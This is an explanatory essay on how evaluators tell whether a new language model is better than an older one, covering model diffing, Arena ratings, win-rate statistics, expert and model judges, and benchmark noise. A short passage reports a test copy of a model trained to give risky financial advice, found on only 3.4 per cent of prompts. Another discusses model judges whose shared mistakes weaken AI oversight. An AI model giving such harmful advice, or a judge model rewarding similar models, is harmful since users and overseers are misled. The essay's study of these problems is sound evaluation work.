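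Fixed test batteries also become less useful as models improve. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro both scored 100 per cent on all four memory subtests, and 3.1 Pro got only about eight more questions right in total. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn that the battery probably won't be sensitive enough for future models. They also conclude that the models' ability to make sense of pictures has largely stagnated, which fits the older models better than the newest. By 3.1 Pro, the score for spotting missing parts had risen to 80 per cent, and the algebra score was the same whether the problems were presented in pictures or in words.

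### Having a model read the answers

A test battery can reveal only the differences its designers thought to test for. Evaluators can instead collect ordinary answers from both models and look for any pattern in the differences, but this takes more reading than most people will do. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) used a language model to automate this search. Given two collections of text, the system looks for a description, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of one collection than of the other.

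Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, also let the user say what kind of difference they cared about. One language model read a few samples from each collection and proposed differences until it had 60. A second model then checked every proposal against the samples and kept only those that were true significantly more often of one collection than of the other. The researchers held back half of each collection so that people could test the remaining proposals on new texts.

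The researchers measured accuracy on 300 pairs of collections, each with a known difference and a distracting one. For example, when the user had asked only about topic, one collection might be mostly about sport and in English, and the other mostly about art and in French. With GPT-4 making the proposals, the system's best answer matched the known difference in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent without the second model's check. Language models can evidently produce plausible differences much more easily than correct ones.

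One experiment came close to asking what a new model does better. Researchers took two models trained on different data and collected the inputs that only the first got right and those that only the second got right. According to the system, one set more often had an informal tone, and human checkers confirmed a difference of about eight percentage points. A tester can use such a result to choose what kind of input to try next.

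*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) presents a system designed specifically for comparing chatbots. GPT-4o reads a sample of paired answers and proposes traits on which they differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two judge models score fresh pairs on each trait, reading every pair in both orders, and the system drops traits on which the judges disagree or the chatbots hardly differ. It then uses the remaining traits to predict which chatbot wrote which answer. GPT-4o proposes new traits based on the pairs the system got wrong, and the cycle repeats, usually three times.

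The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The traits identified the right model 80 per cent of the time but predicted which answer the user preferred only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ten generic traits that GPT-4o had listed in advance predicted preferences about equally well.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written a text. Its accuracy was even higher, at 97.1 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing. Even versions of one model can be easy to tell apart. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) shows that GPT-4o used more bold type and emojis in ChatGPT than through OpenAI's interface for developers. So the fact that a new model's answers are recognisable is not evidence that they are better.

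#### A recent version, step by step

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, simplified the approach and tested it on several pairs of models. Their method works as follows:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, a third model reads the two answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
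3. A program groups differences with similar meanings.
4. The third model sums up each group as one testable statement. The program attaches the statement to whichever model most of the group pointed to, and drops the group if fewer than 65 per cent agree.
5. A judge model checks the statements against the original answers and then against answers to 500 fresh prompts. It doesn't know which model each statement is supposed to describe.

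The last step gives two numbers. Frequency is the share of fresh prompts on which the judge finds the behaviour stronger in one answer than in the other. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it is stronger in the predicted model's answer. Earlier work combined them into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues point out that a behaviour found on 10 per cent of prompts with perfect accuracy gets the same score, 0.1, as one found on every prompt with 55 per cent accuracy.

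GPT-4.5's win rate of 57 per cent on everyday requests is ambiguous in the same way. Separate measures of frequency and accuracy would have helped to explain it.

In one test, the researchers compared a small model with a copy trained with other researchers' methods to give risky financial advice. The method reported with 100 per cent accuracy that the copy gave harmful advice, but this happened on only 3.4 per cent of prompts, so someone trying 20 random prompts would have had an even chance of never seeing it. In another test, they compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes in formatting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

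They also adapted a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A separate model reads both sets of answers, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder splits that model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. A program then counts which features appear more often with one model's answers. This was about as accurate as having a model read the answers and report the differences, but its findings were more literal. For example, when the first method reported more tables, this one reported more of the "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters" used to draw them.

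#### False alarms and blind spots

A system that tests 100 false statements and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time will accept about five of them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) guards against this by limiting the expected share of false findings among those it accepts to 5 per cent. It proposes differences separately for each type of prompt and tests them on held-out answers, with the model's identity hidden. It also tests whether each accepted difference holds for other types of prompt.

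A finding is most useful if it includes the kind of input that reveals the difference. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a prompt for an auditing model to produce a ranked list of predictions, each describing a kind of input and the response to expect. Another tester can try such a prediction immediately, which is harder with a general claim that one model has better taste.

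None of this helps if the system doesn't detect that an answer is wrong. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but not that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. This is a serious gap for someone studying a scale-up, because people reported fewer made-up facts as one of GPT-4's main improvements.

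Kempf's judge has a similar limitation. It is instructed to use only the texts in front of it, not outside knowledge, so it has no proper way to check an obscure fact. It did support, with 72 per cent accuracy, a finding that one retrained model made things up more often, so it can detect some such errors. The researchers wanted to find unexpected changes in behaviour. Under their guide for scoring how interesting a finding is, a difference in how well the models do a task is not enough, although better performance is the main thing people hope for from a scale-up.

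### Choosing prompts on which the models disagree

All these methods need prompts that bring out the difference. If 2 per cent of ordinary prompts clearly separate a new model from an old one, a tester who tries 20 at random has about a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^20). To have a 95 per cent chance, the tester would have to try about 150.

Suppose a program instead runs all 1,000 prompts through both models, which takes much more computation, and ranks the prompts by how much the answers differ. If the 20 useful prompts all rank in the top 100, a tester who still reads only 20 pairs, picked at random from that group, can expect to find four useful ones and has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding none.

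*Which LLM to pick?* (2026) compares several methods, including one that asks for a human verdict only when the models' answers differ substantially, since a verdict on two near-identical answers does little to show which model is better. *PromptSplit* (2026) looks for categories of prompts on which two models diverge. A category is more useful than a single example because a tester can write new prompts of the same kind and check whether the difference holds.

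*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared how 12 models answered questions that each involved two values. Its researchers generated the questions and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. Disagreement among the 12 models was high on 43,960 questions. Because the search was for differences in character, it would miss a question on which a stronger model reasoned better but favoured the same values.

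How well a search for differences between models works depends on how it measures disagreement. Two answers can mean the same thing in almost entirely different words, or differ only by a digit that makes one of them wrong. Kempf and colleagues searched for the individual tokens on which two models' predictions differed most and found mainly low-level formatting. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a careful search would also compare the old model's answers across runs to see how much difference to expect by chance.

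Models can also disagree in ways that have nothing to do with quality. *Forty Questions* (2026) tries to identify models from their one-word answers. It identified the right model 67.5 per cent of the time with ten randomly chosen questions, and 81.1 per cent of the time with ten questions chosen because they separated the models well. The most reliable of the chosen questions concerned a bird, a dessert, a landmark and a reptile. Models have different favourite birds, for example, but the question has no right answer. According to the paper, the advantage of the chosen questions would probably be smaller on new models, because they were selected to fit the models tested.

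Researchers with access to two models' probabilities can compare their predictions directly. *Model-diff* (2024) searches for inputs to which two models assign very different probabilities. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds small contexts in which one model predicts the next word or punctuation mark better than another, such as "were" in "if you were" or an exclamation mark after an emotional statement. Gains like these lower a model's loss, but users would probably never notice them.

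Finally, prompts chosen to bring out disagreement can't show how often a user would see a difference. In the example above, about four of the tester's 20 prompts (20 per cent) separate the models, but only 2 per cent of prompts in ordinary use would. A search can turn up clear cases, but testers need a random sample of ordinary prompts to find out how common they are.

### Cherry-picking and what a sample can prove

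The examples that reach the public have been selected again, because people choose what to post. One contributor to *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that people like to share good samples, and that critics like to share bad ones even more.

Even mild selection has a large effect. If a tester picks the best of ten poems from one model and compares it with a single poem from another, the first model will win about 91 per cent of the time even when the two are equally good. This is because the best of the 11 poems has a ten in 11 chance of being one of the first model's ten.

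Testers can avoid this problem by publishing everything. Davis said he was reporting every GPT-3 example he had run with that prompt. The *'GPT-4.5' directory*, a collection of highlights kept by the writer Gwern Branwen, links to several pieces of humour by the model, a benchmark of obscure scientific facts, and an item on its "shockingly impressive" ability to work out where a photo was taken. The photo example is the kind the commenter had asked for, since checking a location doesn't require taste. But a highlight doesn't show how many photos the model got wrong, or how well GPT-4o would have done with the same ones.

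Some differences show only across several answers. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), people judging the variety of a model's writing needed to see from a handful to hundreds of outputs. One participant noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet might have many different plots, but all featured a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

Gwern wrote of GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model that solves a problem it couldn't have solved by luck must have some ability to solve it, but a failure may be due to an unclear prompt, too few examples or the wrong settings. For instance, GPT-3 could sort a list of integers with the right kind of prompt but failed when the prompt presented the task differently.

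One of those settings is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. The contributor who complained about selective sharing pointed out that if this answer is wrong, a critic can repeat the test any number of times and get the same failure. With some randomness and a way to rank several answers, the same model might answer correctly nearly every time.

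Repeated failures are still evidence that a model rarely solves a problem, as long as the tries are independent. A model with a 14 per cent chance of success on each try would fail 20 times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, so 20 failures make a much higher success rate unlikely. But this applies only to the prompt the tester used. A success may also be luck, because a model that guesses on a four-option question has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

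Gwern's point makes it harder to show that a scale-up has produced something new. A sample can show that the new model can do a task, but failed samples can't show that the old model couldn't, because the tester may not have found the prompt that works on it. Similarly, people who looked for clear cases with GPT-4.5 and didn't find any may not have tried the right prompts. Their failure is weak evidence if they tried a few dozen prompts that came to mind, and would be considerably stronger evidence if they had searched through thousands of prompts on which the two models disagreed.

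## How do judges decide which model is better, and when do they miss a real gain?

Once a tester has prompts that bring out a difference, the usual next step is a blind paired comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which.

The win rate from such comparisons depends heavily on how the tester counts ties. Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs, prefers the new model's answer in 20, prefers the old model's in 6 and sees no difference in the other 74. If the tester splits the ties evenly, the new model's win rate is 57 per cent. Leaving them out gives 77 per cent, and counting them as wins for the new model gives 94 per cent. OpenAI published its win rates for GPT-4.5 without a count of ties. thezvi wanted the test repeated with an "about the same" button, which would have shown how often the judges saw any real difference.

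### From a win rate to a rating

Public leaderboards usually report ratings, on a scale borrowed from chess. If one model wins a share p of its comparisons with another, the gap between their ratings is

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction is the odds of winning, so a model that wins ten times for every loss is 400 points ahead. The table converts the win rates that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to points, and adds a 51 per cent win rate for comparison. The last column gives the number of comparisons a tester would need to distinguish each win rate from 50 per cent.

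| Win rate | Where it comes from | Rating gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Hypothetical | 7 | about 19,600 |
| 56.8% | GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, creative requests | 48 | about 420 |
| 57.0% | GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, everyday requests | 49 | about 400 |
| 63.2% | GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, professional requests | 94 | about 110 |
| 70.2% | GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | 149 | about 46 |

Rating gaps add up, unlike win rates. If model B wins 57 per cent of the time against A, and C wins 57 per cent against B, then C should win about 64 per cent against A. A series of steps that are each hard to see can therefore produce an obvious difference.

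With hundreds of models, most pairs are compared too rarely to have a reliable win rate of their own. Leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model to give each language model one score, choosing the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that this calculation can use all the results at once. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, first used Elo, the chess method, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. It switched to Bradley–Terry at the end of 2023, when it had about 130,000 votes, and its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the new ratings were much more stable.

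Giving each model a single score assumes that "better" means the same thing on every prompt. If one model writes better code and another writes better letters, their ratings will depend on how many visitors ask for code and how many ask for letters.

### Why five prompts settle so little

The last column of the table assumes the two standards that researchers most often use. If the models are equally good, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5 per cent of the time. If the difference is real, the test should detect it 80 per cent of the time. The number of comparisons needed is then

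n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

Halving the win rate's distance from 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to confirm which model people prefer, because that distance is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula. A group of friends could confirm GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 in an afternoon, but they would need hundreds of prompts to confirm GPT-4.5's advantage on creative requests.

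Karpathy's polls had only five prompts, and their many voters don't make up for that. If 10,000 people compare two jokes and 35 per cent prefer the new model's, the tester learns very precisely how people feel about those two jokes, but little about how the models would do on another prompt, or even on the same prompt if each wrote another joke. The sample size for comparing the models is therefore the number of prompts, and with only five, a slightly better model could have lost four by bad luck.

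The polls couldn't have proved that GPT-4.5 was better either. Even if it had won all five, the result would have missed the 5 per cent standard, because one of two equally good models would win every poll 6.25 per cent of the time.

### Length, formatting and warmth

More prompts reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of habits that all voters share. By 2024, LMSYS was wondering why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience with it suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a test of whether voters were rewarding style.

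For each pair of answers, LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than one between 500 and 520. It did the same for the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. It then added these four quantities to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which estimated the effect of each alongside the models' ratings. A model's resulting score estimates how it would do against a rival that wrote at the same length with the same formatting.

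Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled these quantities by their standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56 per cent of votes. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points, nearly as much as GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o on creative requests.

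After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Small models had apparently learned to write the kind of answer voters like. Without the correction, a larger model could be much more capable but rank hardly any higher because its answers are plainer.

Correcting for length can also hide real improvement. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. If a new model's answers are longer because they contain more useful content, the correction will remove some of the measured gain.

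It's hard to say which way this would have pushed the verdict on GPT-4.5. In OpenAI's example about a failed test, GPT-4o's reply was longer, so a preference for length would have favoured it. But reviewers found GPT-4.5 warmer, and warmth isn't one of LMSYS's four quantities. A friendly tone could have won GPT-4.5 votes that would still have counted as evidence of ability after the correction.

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has since corrected for two more voter biases. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

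### The main arena in 2026

By 21 August 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). With that many votes, it can detect very small differences between models, and most differences near the top are now very small.

IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings for 5–11 October, lists GPT-5.5 in 29th place with 1477 points. The tenth-placed model had 1494. GPT-6 Astra had been on the text leaderboard for a month but wasn't in the top ten, so its score was at most 1494. By these scores, voters would prefer Astra to GPT-5.5 at most about 52 per cent of the time.

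The rankings for 23–29 November, also reported by IT之家, are just as close. First place had 1527 points and 30th place had 1482, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 56 per cent for the first-place model. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A voter comparing those two would prefer the newer one about 51 times out of 100.

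Arena's other leaderboards separate the same models much more clearly. On one, people vote on websites the models built. Another covers longer tasks that models carry out with tools, and Arena scores the models on what happens during the work, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, complains or has to try again. The table shows the November scores, with Arena's margins of error. Some models ran at different effort settings on different leaderboards.

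| Model | Text | Websites | Tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 1769 ± 15 | 16.1% ± 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 1820 ± 11 | 19.1% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 1822 ± 15 | 27.4% ± 3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | outside the top ten | 13.2% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | outside the top ten | 1764 ± 8 | 14.6% ± 2.0 |

Voters couldn't tell Claude Fable 5.2 from Fable 5.1 in text, but Fable 5.2 scored twice as high on tasks with tools. Scores for building websites also rose clearly between generations. Claude Opus 5 led the website leaderboard in August with 1691 points, and Opus 5.5 had 1820 in November. Scores from different months are only roughly comparable, but a 129-point gap would mean that voters preferred the newer model's website about two times out of three.

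The simplest explanation is that most text prompts on Arena are now too easy to reveal differences between the best models, while anyone can see when a website doesn't work. Anthropic may also have trained Fable 5.2 specifically for long tasks, in which case voters had little improvement to see in ordinary conversation.

Even a measure designed for difficult work can miss a gain. Arena's score for how well a model follows corrections used to measure only whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the score in September because the newest models needed correcting less often than others and the old score didn't reflect that. In October it fixed the same flaw in a score for command-line work, which had measured how quickly a model recovered from errors and excluded sessions without errors.

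### When people prefer the less capable model

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company brought the older model back for paying subscribers within days. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and a higher score on a mathematics test gave them no reason to switch. Their preference was valid, but it was poor evidence about which model could do more.

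Votes on a rival leaderboard, where attachment to a familiar product is not a factor, show a similar split. In a March 2026 copy of Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, the chat version of GPT-5 ranked 8th, while GPT-5 set to reason before answering ranked 24th. The same two versions of GPT-5.2 ranked 1st and 11th. Four of the five Claude models listed both with and without reasoning ranked higher without it.

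Reasoning generally makes models better at difficult problems, so these voters were probably asking for things that didn't need reasoning. They may also have disliked waiting, or the drier style that reasoning models tend to have. If judges can prefer the less capable version of a model, a low win rate for a scaled-up model doesn't prove that scaling achieved little.

### Can professionals see more?

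Some defenders of GPT-4.5 said that its improvements were real but that ordinary voters couldn't recognise them. The best evidence on what expert judges can see comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. A typical task includes reference files and requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, that would take a professional about seven hours.

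For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

The graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in 12.5 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39.0 per cent. Ties seem to have made little difference for GPT-4o, since BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* puts its score at 13.7 per cent with ties included. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the study, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of the time.

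GPT-4o was rated about 338 points behind the human experts and GPT-5 about 78 points behind. Under the rating formula, this 260-point gap implies that the graders would have preferred GPT-5's work roughly 82 per cent of the time in a head-to-head comparison. That is a large difference, but it is weak evidence about scale, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model and probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5.

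Professionals can evidently see large differences between models on difficult work, but it is less clear whether this requires expertise. GDPval's graders judged harder tasks than visitors to a public arena do, and they had the source files and far more time. A lay reader who spent an hour checking a budget against its receipts might also notice that the totals were wrong. To separate the effects of expertise and effort, a study would have to give professionals and lay people the same pairs of answers and the same amount of time, and GDPval had no lay group.

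Lay voters also recognized GPT-4.5's strengths. In November 2025, nine months after its release, the model still ranked ninth on Arena's text leaderboard, according to Tekiano's *Classement des meilleurs modèles d'IA en novembre 2025* (2025). It was one place above the much newer Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning.

#### How unreliable judges shrink a gain

The professionals often disagreed with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two graders gave the same verdict 71 per cent of the time. When other experts looked again at tasks on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated GPT-5's work as better about 23 per cent of the time.

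Disagreement of this kind makes a real gain look smaller. Suppose there is a correct verdict for every pair, and each judge reaches it with probability q. If the new model is truly better on a share t of prompts, its expected win rate is

0.5 + (t − 0.5) × (2q − 1).

Two judges who make mistakes independently and are each right about 82 per cent of the time will agree 71 per cent of the time. This only approximates the reliability of GDPval's graders, because they could also call a tie. If a new model is truly better on 80 per cent of prompts, judges as reliable as GDPval's would give it a win rate of about 69 per cent. Judges who were right only 60 per cent of the time would give it 56 per cent.

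Those two figures happen to be close to the win rates that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 and for GPT-4.5 on creative requests. So the creative win rate could be low because GPT-4.5 improved less, or because people judge poems less reliably than factual answers. OpenAI didn't publish how often its testers agreed, which would have helped decide between these explanations.

#### Appearance counts with experts too

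GDPval's graders also cared about how the work looked. They tended to praise Claude Opus 4.1 for its layout and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly, and formatting was the main reason they marked GPT-5 down. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before finishing, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points, with no change to the model.

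The comparison wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who had used these models could have guessed which was which.

A judge who sees only the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, can also miss an improvement in how the model produced it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of models on the GDPval tasks, reported that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Someone who paid for those turns would notice the difference.

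Later GDPval scores are hard to compare with the original ones. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with a score of 1890, followed by GPT-5.5. The score is a rating, so it doesn't give the share of tasks on which professionals would prefer the model's work to a colleague's.

### The dispute over taste

GDPval's tasks have right and wrong totals, but Karpathy's jokes and poems don't, and he put the poll results down to the voters' taste.

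Random mistakes by individual voters can't explain those results. When many people vote on the same pair, independent mistakes mostly cancel out, so the majority will usually be right even if each voter is right only 60 per cent of the time. For the majority to be wrong on four prompts out of five, the voters must have shared a preference for something in the worse answers. That's possible, since LMSYS found that voters prefer longer answers, and people may also like familiar jokes and simple rhymes. But the voters may equally have been right about those four pairs.

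Appeals to taste can become circular. thezvi believes taste is real and matters, but he warned that it risks meaning only whatever people with taste prefer. If someone counts as having taste because they chose GPT-4.5's poem, their choice can't show that the poem is better. The commenter who compared the launches thought the sudden appeal to taste looked like an admission that there were no clear cases.

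One reply is that progress should look like this once a model writes competently. Most readers can spot an ungrammatical sentence, but fewer can tell a good short story from a very good one. Another reader in the same discussion reported that their preference switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 after they looked more closely at some of the examples Gwern had shared. That reader knew which model had written what, though, so expectation may have partly caused the switch.

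A tester could avoid this circular reasoning by choosing judges, such as poetry editors, before anyone sees the answers and for reasons unrelated to language models. If the editors read the poems separately, without the models' names, and mostly agreed, that would suggest they were detecting a real difference. If they disagreed as much as the online workers who tried to recognise GPT-3 in 2021, confidence like Karpathy's would be weak evidence. Agreement wouldn't prove that the preferred poem was better, since editors follow shared fashions too, but it would be much stronger evidence than anyone offered for GPT-4.5.

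### When a model is the judge

Hiring editors or professionals is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models as judges. OpenAI trained one to grade GDPval tasks, and its grades matched those of human experts 66 per cent of the time, five percentage points less than the experts matched one another. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to compare AI systems' work with that of experts on the same tasks. As a check, it also used two other models as judges, and any two of the three agreed on 72.3 to 77.2 per cent of comparisons.

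That is slightly higher than the human experts' 71 per cent, but higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate judgments, because language models make many of the same mistakes and can agree when they are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this affects a model's verdicts. They needed a measure of similarity that wouldn't simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure compares how often two models would choose the same option with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

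similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

It is 0 when two models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and higher when they tend to make the same mistakes.

The researchers took 8,707 difficult multiple-choice questions that also made sense without the options, and had 39 models answer them in both forms. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

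All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of those higher marks were deserved, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against the small Qwen model's 41.

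A judge model from the older generation may share that generation's mistakes, which is a particular problem when judging a scale-up. In an extreme case, the old model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, and the new one gets the same 60 right plus another 20. A judge that shared all the old model's answers would mark all 100 of them correct. It would mark the new model's 20 improvements wrong, so it would give the new model at most 80 and rank it below the old one.

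Real judges are less extreme, and Goel and colleagues found that similarity influenced small judges more than large ones. But they also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so using a newer judge may not remove the problem.

A judge can also fail because the problem is too hard for it. It may be unable to tell a correct solution from a confident wrong one, and will tend to rely on qualities it can assess, such as clarity and length. Giving the judge a correct answer or a detailed marking guide helps, because checking an answer against a guide is easier than solving the problem. *Joules-to-GDP* gave its judge the marking guide and the source files, but didn't show the guide to the systems being judged. For open-ended requests such as poems, though, nobody has a guide that would settle which answer is better.

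### What lets a benchmark separate two models

A benchmark with an answer key doesn't need a judge's opinion, but it can still miss a real difference between models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied what makes some benchmarks better than others at distinguishing between models. They used 30 benchmarks and hundreds of models, most of them far smaller than commercial ones.

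They define signal as how widely different models' scores on a benchmark are spread. They measure it by dividing the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies at random. They measure it by testing the same model at several points near the end of its training, when it is hardly improving, and dividing the standard deviation of those scores by their average.

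A benchmark can fail to show which of two models is better if their scores are too close together or too unsteady. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, scores were steady but the models were very close together. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the models were further apart but their scores were less steady. One small model's accuracy varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last stretch of its training. If two models differ by one point on such a test, their order could easily depend on when their developers stopped training.

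Heineman and colleagues then checked which benchmarks let researchers use small models to predict the ranking of larger ones trained on the same data. Neither signal nor noise alone helped much to identify these benchmarks, but the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the prediction was right.

Adding questions doesn't necessarily improve the ratio. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects, and the 16 with the best ratios separated models better than the full test did. Bad questions are probably part of the reason. Twenty subjects had errors in at least 5 per cent of their questions, and ten of those were among the 20 with the worst ratios.

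Changing how a test is scored had a larger effect. Normally, a model gets a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a weak model that comes closer to solving a problem still scores zero. Heineman and colleagues instead measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6. They also used small models to predict which of two larger ones would do better on the problems. These predictions were right 90 per cent of the time with the new scoring and 51 per cent with the old, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

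The model had been improving all along, but the earlier scoring didn't measure it. However, the new score is a form of loss calculated only on correct answers. It can fall for a long time before the model solves any more problems, and until then a user who asks for a solution will keep getting a wrong one.

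## Do clear gains take time to be found and shared?

If a benchmark can miss progress that a model has already made, so can the model's users. Diffusion lag is the time it takes after a model's release for people to find its clear gains and for those gains to become widely known. According to the diffusion-lag explanation, GPT-4.5 was much better than earlier models at certain things when OpenAI released it, but hardly anyone knew yet what those things were. If this explains the disappointment of February 2025, opinion of GPT-4.5 should have improved over the following months even though the model stayed the same.

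### Finding a case, hearing of it and acting on it

Someone first has to find clear examples of improvement. Until then, even experts who use the newer model every day can't say what it does better. Once people start looking, the list of examples should keep growing, and the older model should fail on the same prompts.

Other people then have to hear about the examples. Until they do, experts can already demonstrate the improvement, but the press and most users don't know about it. Doubters usually change their minds when they see a good example.

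Finally, people have to change how they work. They may accept that the new model is better and still give it only the small jobs they gave the old one. People would then write and talk about the improvement well before it showed up in figures for output or spending.

If the gain was simply small, the list of examples would stay short however long people searched.

Only a delay in finding clear gains, not in sharing them, could explain the early reaction to GPT-4.5, because the people arguing about it were enthusiasts who had access to the model and were looking for examples. With a chatbot, that delay should be short. If only one prompt in 10,000 reveals a clear difference, and 1,000 testers each try 20 prompts a day, their prompts will produce about two clear cases a day. The search would take months only if the testers tried the wrong kinds of prompt or failed to recognise the difference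 when they saw it.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, but researchers didn't publish the best-known papers on step-by-step prompting until 2022. These papers showed that large models solve many more arithmetic and logic problems if the prompt gets them to write out intermediate steps. Small models gained little or nothing, so the method revealed an advantage of scale that most users had missed. But two years overstates the lag, because the papers' main results came from Google's PaLM, which was about three times the size of GPT-3, and from later versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The original model would probably have gained less.

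### The muted reception of o3

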